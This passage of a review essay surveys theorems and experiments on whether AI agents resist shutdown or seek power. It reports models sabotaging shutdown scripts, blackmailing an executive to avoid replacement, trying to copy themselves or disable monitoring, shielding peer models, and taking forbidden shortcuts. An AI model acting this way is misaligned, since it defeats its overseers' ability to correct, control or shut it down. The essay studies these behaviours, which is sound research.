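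The swap changes rewards only for places the robot never visited in training, so the new goal is also training-compatible. If the robot can reach m recurrent states with V above 1, each compatible goal that favours shutdown corresponds to m different compatible goals that favour staying on. The retargetability theorem then implies that at least m/(m + 1) of the compatible goals lead the robot to avoid shutdown. If all compatible goals are equally likely, the probability that the robot accepts shutdown is at most 1/(m + 1). This bound is a quarter with three stations and just under 1 per cent with a hundred.

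The number of states that count depends on the discount factor. A place where the robot can stay has V above 1 only if the robot can reach it within 22 steps at γ = 0.9, or within 459 steps at γ = 0.99.

Giving the reward for shutdown only once greatly changes how often shutdown is optimal. Suppose the three stations are one step away, γ = 0.9, and we draw all four rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then optimal for only one reward function in 4,000, because its reward has to be more than ten times that of the best station. If we draw the rewards between −1 and 0 instead, shutdown is optimal about 86 per cent of the time, because an agent that stays on gets a penalty at every step. Krakovna and Kramar assume non-negative rewards for simplicity, but designers often give agents a small penalty for each step so that they finish quickly.

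### Whether compatible goals are equally likely

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. In his example, you come across someone's unattended pet albino snake. You could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. You have probably never been in this situation, but the number of bad options hardly affects the chance that you will walk away, because you have learned from other situations how to treat animals and other people's property.

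If all compatible goals were equally likely, an artificial agent would have no such guidance, and a goal that favours walking away would be as likely as one that favours stealing the snake. Thorstad argues that this assumption conflicts with what researchers know about leading AI systems, which learn to represent features such as theft and apply them to new cases. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either. He thinks an agent that has met similar situations may likewise work out that it should honour a new shutdown request, especially an urgent one with good reasons behind it.

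Thorstad is right that equal likelihood is implausible, and without it the bound of 1/(m + 1) no longer follows. But his example depends on the agent having relevant experience. He acknowledges that current training may give agents little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and that adding plenty of both to training would make agents safer. He argues that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't show this, because it assumes that training has no influence on unfamiliar states.

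A defender of the theorem's conclusion can reply that ordinary task rewards already favour staying on, so an agent that generalises from similar situations may be less likely to accept shutdown. The chance that the parcel robot accepts shutdown in the new warehouse may then be well below a quarter. It may be much higher if the robot's training included many shutdown requests and rewarded it for complying. Thorstad's objection therefore undermines the calculation but doesn't show that trained agents will usually accept shutdown.

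### How goals generalise in mazes

Experiments on small agents also count against equal likelihood. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents trained on one object, and 96 trained on one object and then another. Each maze contained only the current target, so training never required a choice between objects. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes the agent had never seen.

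The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would usually prefer in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. This gives some support to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that agents learn something like a goal. It isn't evidence against the goals being random, because an agent with a randomly chosen reward function could be just as consistent.

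The evidence against them is that the preferences depended on the training. If all compatible goals were equally likely, training on a red cross wouldn't affect an agent's choice between a blue cross and a black ring. But agents tended to choose objects that shared features with their training target, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on two objects, one after the other, still valued features of the first even when the second didn't share them.

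Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. They fitted it only to agents trained on a single target, and it predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explained relatively little of the variation overall. All the agents used the same type of network and training algorithm, with one run for each training sequence. If the same pattern holds for shutdown, a robot that first learns to work and later learns to accept shutdown may still place some value on working when the two conflict.

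Learned goals may also fall outside Krakovna and Kramar's compatible set. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner in new mazes unless the cheese had been somewhere else in about 10 per cent of the training mazes. In a similar task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, it was enough for the cheese to be off the dish in about 1 per cent of the training mazes. Below these thresholds, an agent could keep a goal that was wrong in some of its training mazes because it lost little reward.

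The same could happen with shutdown requests. Suppose they come up in 1 per cent of training episodes and the reward for an episode lies between 0 and 1. A robot that ignores every request loses at most 0.01 per episode on average, which training may not be precise enough to correct. So adding a few shutdown requests to training may not be enough to make the robot obey them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to fix this by concentrating training on the mazes where the agent had the highest *regret*, meaning it fell furthest short of the best possible reward. They proved that an agent which comes close to minimising its worst-case regret will do nearly as well as possible on the intended goal in any mix of the mazes covered. In the experiments, the regret-based methods usually needed fewer informative mazes than standard training. Their most flexible method worked even if only one in 100,000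 of the original training mazes was informative, provided they calculated regret exactly. It did worse than standard training in a harder task with keys and chests when they estimated regret from the agent's own results.

Their approach also requires a way to generate the rare cases and a correct reward in each of them. To apply it to shutdown, designers would have to create situations in which an agent gains by resisting shutdown, and reliably reward the agent for complying.

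## Philosophical tests of power-seeking for arbitrary goals

Theorems about trained agents depend on which goals training produces. Some researchers instead use decision-theoretic models with no learning algorithm to ask what an ideally rational agent would do if its goal could be anything.

### Taking resources from places that don't matter

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions the agent can take there. An action may use up resources, produce new ones, or both. The agent scores the final state of each region separately, adds up the scores, and picks a strategy with the highest total.

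Suppose the parcel robot works in a warehouse next to a staff canteen and has enough charge to deliver 10 parcels. The canteen contains a spare battery with enough charge to replace what the robot uses to fetch it and to power four more deliveries. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this a "cheap lunch", because it uses some resources at first but causes no lasting loss. If the robot's score doesn't depend on the canteen and the robot has no other source of charge, every optimal strategy takes resources from the canteen.

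Another of their theorems covers a robot that cares a little about the canteen. Let Δu be the difference between the canteen's best and worst scores. If the extra resources raise the score elsewhere by more than Δu, every optimal strategy still takes them. For example, if the resources are worth four extra parcels and Δu is worth three, the robot goes into the canteen to get them. If Δu is worth five, the theorem doesn't show whether it does.

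These theorems establish only that the agent takes at least one action in the region that yields new resources, which could be buying electricity from the canteen. To show how far an agent might go, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy or spend a unit to flip a bit, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about a region and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it burns every bit in that region, or all but one. If it does care about the region, it leaves at most one 0 there. In both cases, anyone living in the region who valued its original pattern of bits would lose that pattern.

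Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue against the expectation that powerful machines will trade with humanity or leave it alone. In the model, the agent trades only while trading yields more resources than taking them. Abundant resources in space don't protect the Earth either, because the agent can use the Earth's resources as well.

The result depends on the agent caring little about a region compared with what it can gain there, and the model gives no estimate of how many goals meet this condition. The model is also of little use for studying shutdown, because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can therefore represent its death only crudely, for example as a state of some region after which its actions have no effect.

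### Desires drawn at random

An agent with randomly chosen desires would almost never be exactly indifferent to anything. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the convergence thesis on Sia, the superintelligent agent from his earlier draft. We know nothing about Sia's desires, which Gallow represents by a function D that gives a number to every *world*, or way things might turn out. The expected utility of an act is the probability-weighted average of D over the worlds it might lead to.

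Gallow calls Sia's desires randomly sampled if they meet three conditions:

- The expected value of D is the same number, μ, for every world.
- D is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

Under these conditions, Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, whatever the acts are. Every possible set of desires has a mirror image, in which each value moves to the other side of μ. The mirror image is equally likely and reverses her preference. If Sia faces a single choice between resisting shutdown and accepting it, she is therefore equally likely to prefer either one.

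With three or more options, Sia tends to avoid leaving things to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over several worlds, so it tends to lie close to the mean μ and is less likely to be the highest. Suppose two acts have certain outcomes and a third leads to either of two other worlds with equal probability. If we draw Sia's desires from the same normal distribution, she picks the uncertain act about 30 per cent of the time and each of the others about 35 per cent. Gallow doubts that this bias favours survival, because a novel and disruptive agent may make the future less predictable by staying alive.

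A one-off choice is a poor test of instrumental convergence, though, because survival and resources are useful mainly for what they allow an agent to do later. Gallow therefore also considers sequences of choices. In one example, Sia is offered a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes and desires drawn independently from the same distribution, she takes the first prize only if she likes it best of all ten, so she waits nine times in ten. Random desires thus make Sia more likely to choose acts that lead to more choices later.

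Randomly drawn desires also tend to favour Sia keeping the desires she has. Suppose she will have to choose between *a* and *b*, and can first adopt new desires that would make her choose *a*. If she adopts them, she ends up in one world, with the new desires and *a*. If she keeps her current desires, she can choose the better of two worlds, one with *a* and one with *b*. With the same kind of random draw, keeping them is best two times in three. Gallow expects this bias in many other decisions, and notes that it may make Sia unlikely to let people shut her down to change her desires.

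### Why survival is different

Gallow nevertheless concludes that we shouldn't think Sia is more likely than not to choose what promotes her own survival. He imagines that she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing risks her life but leads to more choices. If the game lasts at most two rounds and we draw her desires about its five possible endings from the same normal distribution, she plays the first round 64 per cent of the time.

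So keeping options open can conflict with staying alive. But this is less reassuring about shutdown than it sounds. In the warehouse with three stations, staying on can be best three times in four under Gallow's random desires, the same share as under Turner and colleagues' uniform rewards. More generally, if accepting shutdown leaves Sia nothing further to decide, any one plan that involves staying on has an even chance of beating shutdown, and having more such plans can't lower the chance that at least one does. Gallow's conclusion is best read as denying that survival has an advantage in every decision, and he also states it in that weaker form.

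The advantage may still be small. If each station could lead to a great many equally likely outcomes, the share of desires that favour staying on would fall from three quarters towards a half. When a reader of the draft raised a case in which later choices involved more uncertainty, Gallow answered that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

Gallow's method differs from the count over reward functions mainly in what a goal can be about. In Turner and colleagues' MDPs, rewards attach to states and add up over time. Gallow's worlds include the choices Sia makes, so she may prefer working to being off but dislike disobeying an order more than being off. A reward function can express this only if the state records the disobedience. Gallow argues that real agents face such "grand world" decisions, whereas Turner and colleagues and Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from models that leave some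 of this information out. For example, an agent that loves calculating the digits of π might not want to stop calculating in order to put people's atoms to other uses.

Gallow also assumes that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent, which Turner and colleagues do not need for their shuffling argument. This is hard to accept for anything we would recognise as a goal. It means that learning that Sia loves a world with a thousand paperclips gives us no information about how she would feel about a world with a thousand and one. Gallow says that the assumption to challenge is the way he spreads probabilities over desires.

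Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, avoids choosing a distribution over goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, stopping the agent early makes success less likely. Clark therefore argues that people's power to override an agent makes any goal the agent regards as settled harder to achieve, unless the goal depends on those people's welfare or the agent expects them to correct its mistakes. This establishes the incentive's direction without counting goals, but only by excluding goals for which an override is harmless or helpful. Clark concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive isn't enough to predict what an agent will do without also knowing the incentive's strength.

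### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney assumes less about random goals than Gallow does. His random agent's utilities don't have to be independent, as long as every way of shuffling them among the outcomes is equally likely. He asks which of two positions such an agent would choose, and distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. A way of ranking positions is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

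Tarsney understands power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability. He compares these ranges in four ways:

| Position A gives more power than B if | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Strict |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and every slight variation on each | Absolute |
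| After relabelling the outcomes, A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Weak |
| After relabelling the outcomes, A offers every lottery that B offers, and every slight variation on each | Strict |

Suppose the parcel robot expects one of three outcomes with equal probability, and a bigger battery would let it move up to 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Unless it values all three equally, it has an incentive to get the battery. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the battery raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6. It would therefore accept a risk of up to one in six that trying to get the battery leads to the worst outcome.

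These comparisons leave many pairs of positions unranked. A measure of power that could rank any two would help, but Tarsney proves that no such complete ranking is even weakly convergent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions. From the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. From the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves 1/12 for each of the others.

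| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Tarsney's conditions on random goals allow almost all agents to be of either kind, so we can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about where its goals come from. Turner and colleagues' POWER measure can rank any two states only because it starts from a particular distribution of reward functions.

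The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no other position would serve it much better. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like today's, in which even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and pursuing it is risky.

How much an agent would risk still depends on what it would otherwise get. From the second position in the example, the agent that is hard to please would accept up to a 75 per cent risk of getting nothing for a chance of absolute power. The agent that is easy to please can already get all it wants from the first position, so it would accept no such risk.

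An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all agree if any of them asked for different toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. He thinks power is probably at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way.

### From useful means to catastrophe

Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those means. Thorstad adds *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that agents would pursue such means so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He argues that the case for an existential risk from power-seeking AI needs this last claim.

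Thorstad finds that the theorems about reward functions reach Goal Pursuit for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not for power. We can place the other formal results in the same way:

| Result | Strongest claim it supports | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | None of the three | They show what incentives one set-up allows |
| Results on interruption and reward tampering | None of the three | They concern particular algorithms or designs |
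| Turner and colleagues | Goal Pursuit, for options and avoiding shutdown | Optimal agents and shuffled rewards |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Goal Pursuit, for options | Changing the agent's settings changes where it ends up |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Goal Pursuit, for avoiding shutdown | All training-compatible goals are equally likely |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Goal Pursuit, for resources | The agent cares little about the region it takes them from |
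| Gallow | Goal Pursuit, for later choices and, in many decisions, present desires | Independent random desires |
| Tarsney | Goal Pursuit, for a wider range of lotteries | The agent's options can be ranked by power |

Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. An agent's resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't switch it off if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it was trying to do so. One could explain that by showing either that agents would see disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown or that it would keep their options open. But Gallow points out that a future without people might contain fewer choices for an agent, because other agents force it to make decisions.

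The criticism is fair if someone presents the theorems as evidence of a coming catastrophe. But an agent that resists shutdown is a problem for corrigibility even if it does not seek to control anyone, and Goal Pursuit is the claim relevant to that problem.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closest to showing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since their agent may strip the region where people live of its resources. Thorstad objects that a result of this kind depends on how an agent trades some values off against others and has little to do with instrumental convergence. The outcome in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model does depend on how much the agent values people compared with what it could do with their resources.

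### How defenders of the risk argument can reply

Defenders can accept most of this and treat convergence as one premise among several. According to Tarsney, the argument also requires that it is hard to be confident before deployment that training has removed a default tendency to seek power, and that a superhumanly capable agent with this tendency would be dangerous. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because reliable alignment may not be hard.

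A more direct defence starts from misaligned goals. Designers may reward the wrong thing, a goal that worked in training may generalise badly, and the fault may be hard to detect in a complex system. Thorstad agrees that some of this will happen, but says that the misalignment would have to be extreme to pose a threat. An agent that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous agent would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighed the harm.

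Thorstad also complains that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused, on the grounds that this would cause unnecessary harm. The answer is evidence that the model can recognise the moral objection to the plan, but much weaker evidence of what an agent would do if it could carry the plan out. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation.

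Defenders can also point to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem that an agent that cares a little about a region will still take its resources whenever it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there. A more capable agent may be able to do more with the same resources, so a degree of concern that restrained a weak agent might not restrain a strong one. Greater capability alone doesn't guarantee this, however, because an agent's concern for people could be strong enough to outweigh any gain within its reach.

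Tarsney cites Nate Sharadin as a sceptic about instrumental convergence arguments in general. Gallow accepts that these arguments contain some truth, but thinks that understanding the danger will take careful empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

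## Shutdown experiments on language models and what they show about intention

Gallow wants empirical work on what AI systems desire, but experimenters can observe only what a system does. A language model that interferes with its own shutdown may be trying to stay running so it can finish a task. It may also have misread its instructions, imitated stories about machines from its training text, or learned to overcome any obstacle to finishing a task. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a causal definition of intention that separates the effects an agent acts to bring about from the side effects of its actions.

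### Intended effects and side effects

Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for it were the outcome guaranteed either way. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

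We can apply this to the earlier button example, in which running is worth 10, disabling the button is worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 5. Suppose the agent were guaranteed to stay on even if it left the button alone. Leaving it alone would then be worth 10, so the agent would no longer disable it. In the original example, therefore, the agent disables the button with the intention of staying on.

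By contrast, the agent that cut out its shutdown button to lay a cable stayed on only as a side effect. It scored 11 for cutting out the button and 10 for leaving it in place, whether it was running or off. If it had been guaranteed to stay on, leaving the button in place would still have scored 10, so it would still have had a reason to cut the button out.

In the formal definition, π is the policy the agent follows and π̂ is an alternative. Y is a set of variables, and W is a set of settings, where a setting is one way that all the chance events could turn out. The agent intends the values of Y in the settings W if

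E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed in W at its values under π]

and neither Y nor W contains anything unnecessary. In the button example, we need to guarantee that the agent stays on only in the setting where the supervisor presses the button. The agent therefore intends to stay on in that setting. It doesn't intend to stay on when nobody presses the button, because it would have done so anyway.

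Y can contain several variables because an agent may act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but she doesn't intend to get the charity's newsletter, which she also receives, because the set meets the definition without it.

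The instrumental control incentive reverses this calculation by keeping the agent's decision and removing the decision's effect on shutdown, which lowers the value of disabling the button from 9 to 4. Ward and colleagues' test takes the alternative decision and adds that effect, which raises the value of leaving the button alone from 5 to 10. They proved that the same diagrams admit both.

An agent can have an incentive to stay on without intending to. When disabling the shutdown button carried a penalty of 6, the agent had this incentive but didn't disable the button. It would have done so without the penalty, so it left the button alone to avoid the penalty. It intended neither to be shut down nor to stay on. Intention is therefore better suited to determining whether an agent acts on an incentive.

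The definition counts necessary means as intended. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, just as it intends to get the beans. To find out whether staying on is only a means, we have to guarantee the end it is supposed to serve and see whether the agent still resists shutdown. Suppose the button agent earns its 10 for a finished job, and a second machine will finish the job if the agent is off. The agent then earns 10 by leaving the button alone and 9 by disabling it, so it leaves the button alone. An agent that earned the 10 for running would still disable it. Guaranteeing that the agent stays on wouldn't distinguish these two agents, because neither would then disable the button.

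### Inferring intentions from behaviour

The definition of intention depends on what the agent believes and values, which experimenters usually can't see in a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is fixed in the environment. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that does as well as possible under every intervention and chooses one policy over another only when the chosen policy is strictly better. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet them.

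Ward and colleagues first apply the test to the *CoinRun* agent that ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It did so even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. A strict test would require the researchers to fix every combination of outcomes that includes getting the coin, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible.

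With GPT-4, the intervention was an extra sentence in the prompt. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" and said that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first got the user to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana". By this test, an instruction in a prompt is enough to give a language model an instrumental goal.

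Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The added sentence named the explosive, so GPT-4 may have recognised only then what it was translating, or it may have started to give more weight to avoiding harm. Shutdown experiments have the same weakness, because an extra sentence about shutdown may change how a model understands its task as well as what it expects to happen.

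### Shutdown during a maths task

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

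Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 per cent when the prompt explained that shutdown mattered even if it interfered with the current task, and to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) gives a figure of about 90 per cent for Grok 4 under strengthened instructions, but that figure refers to an October 2025 update by Palisade, so the two accounts may describe different prompts.

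Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) tested three models in a similar environment. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared when they also told the models how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to ask for the next problem. It stayed at zero when they said the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. The models also complied every time if the request came after they had finished the problems.

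Asking the model to shut down after it has finished the task comes close to Ward and colleagues' test, because the model no longer needs to stay on to complete it. If staying on were a goal in itself, the model would have had as much reason to resist after finishing as before. Its compliance suggests that it had resisted because the task was unfinished, although a clear order could also have outweighed a weak preference for staying on.

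Rajamanoharan and Nanda attribute the resistance to shutdown mainly to ambiguous instructions, but this doesn't rule out an instrumental goal. Ambiguity can explain why a model put the maths problems before the shutdown request, but not why it then interfered with the script. The obvious reason is that it couldn't finish the problems once it was off. In that case, the model misjudged its users' priorities and also intended to stay on in order to finish. That goal would have come from its prompt, and a better prompt could remove it.

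This account fits less well with Chin's report that Palisade found more resistance when models were told they would never run again. A model that aimed only to solve the maths problems would have no more reason to resist permanent shutdown than temporary shutdown, since both interrupt its work. But talk of permanent shutdown could also prompt a model to imitate stories about machines that fight to survive, so the difference isn't clear evidence that models value survival.

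Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He denies that the maths experiment is much evidence about shutdown when an agent's actions would be catastrophic, because it involved only one task, the task involved no significant harm, clearer instructions weakened the result, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance. The last reason holds only when the prompt includes an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, three models resisted nearly every time, and designers can't count on every future user to include it.

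### Threats in fictional companies

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's emails. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Chin reports that telling models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made these threats less common but didn't eliminate them.

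The experimenters had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to achieve their goals, and said they hadn't seen such behaviour in real use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that the models sometimes reasoned about their value to the organisation rather than about themselves. Because harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal, the scenarios may have measured problem-solving instead of self-preservation. They also resemble thriller plots, so it is hard to rule out that the models were imitating fiction.

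Chin also describes tests of OpenAI's o1 by Apollo Research, published in December 2024, in which the experimenters gave the model a strong goal and let it discover that it would soon be replaced. It tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of tests. In other tests, it tried to disable its monitoring about 5 per cent of the time, and less than 1 per cent of the time when the experimenters removed the instructions to pursue its goal strongly. We would expect this drop if the model disabled the monitoring to protect its goal, but the instructions may also have suggested that the experimenters wanted it to put the goal above everything else. Apollo describes these as tests of what o1 can do, not of what it tends to do.

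Models may also protect each other. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* distinguishes attempts by models to avoid changes to their preferences, harmful responses to replacement threats, and attempts to keep other models from being shut down. Models often tried to prevent another model's shutdown without any explicit incentive. If protecting another model doesn't help a model complete its task or survive, instrumental convergence is a poor explanation. A simpler explanation would be that models learned the habit from human writing about loyalty, but the behaviour alone doesn't establish this.

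### What training contributes

Researchers can test imitation more directly by changing a model's training data. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on answers that treat the model's continued operation as worth preserving. One training answer to "Are you alive?" says that the model isn't biologically alive, then argues that shutting it down would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers tested the trained models in 36 conversations about topics such as shutdown and replacement. In one example that a judging model scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the trained model clearly argued for its continued operation but didn't refuse or deceive anyone.

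A language model can argue against shutdown by imitating its training text, even when it has no task that shutdown would interrupt. Its stated wish to continue is therefore weak evidence of instrumental reasoning. But the fact that imitation can produce such arguments doesn't show that it would also make a model sabotage a shutdown script.

Training text can also reduce the behaviour. According to Chin, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training on safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate in its test from 65 to 19 per cent. More recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. Chin warns that the same motive will reappear in other forms, and cites four other problems Anthropic found, including tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. But these problems don't obviously protect the model or its goal, so they are little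 evidence of a shared motive.

Reinforcement learning may also cause models to resist shutdown. Chin reports that Palisade's researchers suggest rewarding models for correct answers in maths and coding may teach them to work around obstacles, even when this means ignoring instructions. A model trained this way might resist shutdown without working out that it needs to stay on. In most tests this habit would look the same as an instrumental goal, but it should persist when getting round the obstacle no longer helps with the task.

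Researchers could test Palisade's suggestion by comparing versions of one model that had received different amounts of such training. An older comparison concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Davaripour's *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues (2023) found a stronger stated preference for avoiding shutdown in models with more of this training. That finding doesn't establish whether training to finish tasks makes models resist shutdown, because it came from questionnaires and because training on people's preferences may have different effects from training on correct answers. Davaripour also cautions that a preference for continuing in simulated shutdown scenarios doesn't show a motive.

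### Changing whether a shortcut helps

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied how useful a shortcut was while keeping most of the task the same. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks in a computer terminal. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or keeping a virtual machine running past its scheduled end. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for two thirds of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

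In one comparison, the rules allowed the shortcut in both versions, but it helped with the task in only one. The models took it about 8 per cent of the time when it helped and about 0.5 per cent when it didn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. We would not expect such a drop if they took any available shortcut out of habit. But because the models had permission, this comparison can't show whether they would break a rule when doing so helped with the task.

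When the shortcut was forbidden but the official procedure worked, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the experimenters blocked the official procedure, models took the forbidden shortcut in 37. Under Ward and colleagues' test, this supports the view that models took the shortcut in order to finish the task, because they had little reason to use it when another action would also let them finish. Even with no permitted way to finish, models stayed within the rules in more than 80 per cent of runs.

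Misunderstanding doesn't explain most of the cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues checked the records and found 83 in which the model clearly used the shortcut for its task. In 69 of these, the model had opened the relevant policy or a document that stated the limits before it acted. Opening a document doesn't prove the model understood the rule, and vaguer rules raised the overall rate by 4.8 points. In a small follow-up on two Gemini models with the official procedure blocked, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

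Raising the stakes of the task made no difference, and adding an existential framing on top lowered the rate by only half a percentage point. The models mentioned the possibility of being in a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, though they could have suspected it without writing it down.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that instrumental incentives probably cause part of the behaviour, but they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. They also say the results alone don't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. The experiment varied whether a shortcut helped with a given task, whereas the thesis concerns means that help with many goals. Most of the shortcuts also had nothing to do with the model's own shutdown.

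### Interrupting ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models responded to requests to stop during ordinary software work. They inserted the requests at various points in records of agents solving coding and command-line problems, and of developers working with an AI assistant. The model could ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which showed whether it came from the trusted operator. Over 63,000 tests, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent in the developer conversations.

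The researchers had earlier run the two benchmarks without any way to verify the shutdown request. They also hid a shutdown request in files and query results that the models read during command-line tasks. The correct response to a request hidden this way is to ignore it.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for hidden request, out of 32 |
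|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
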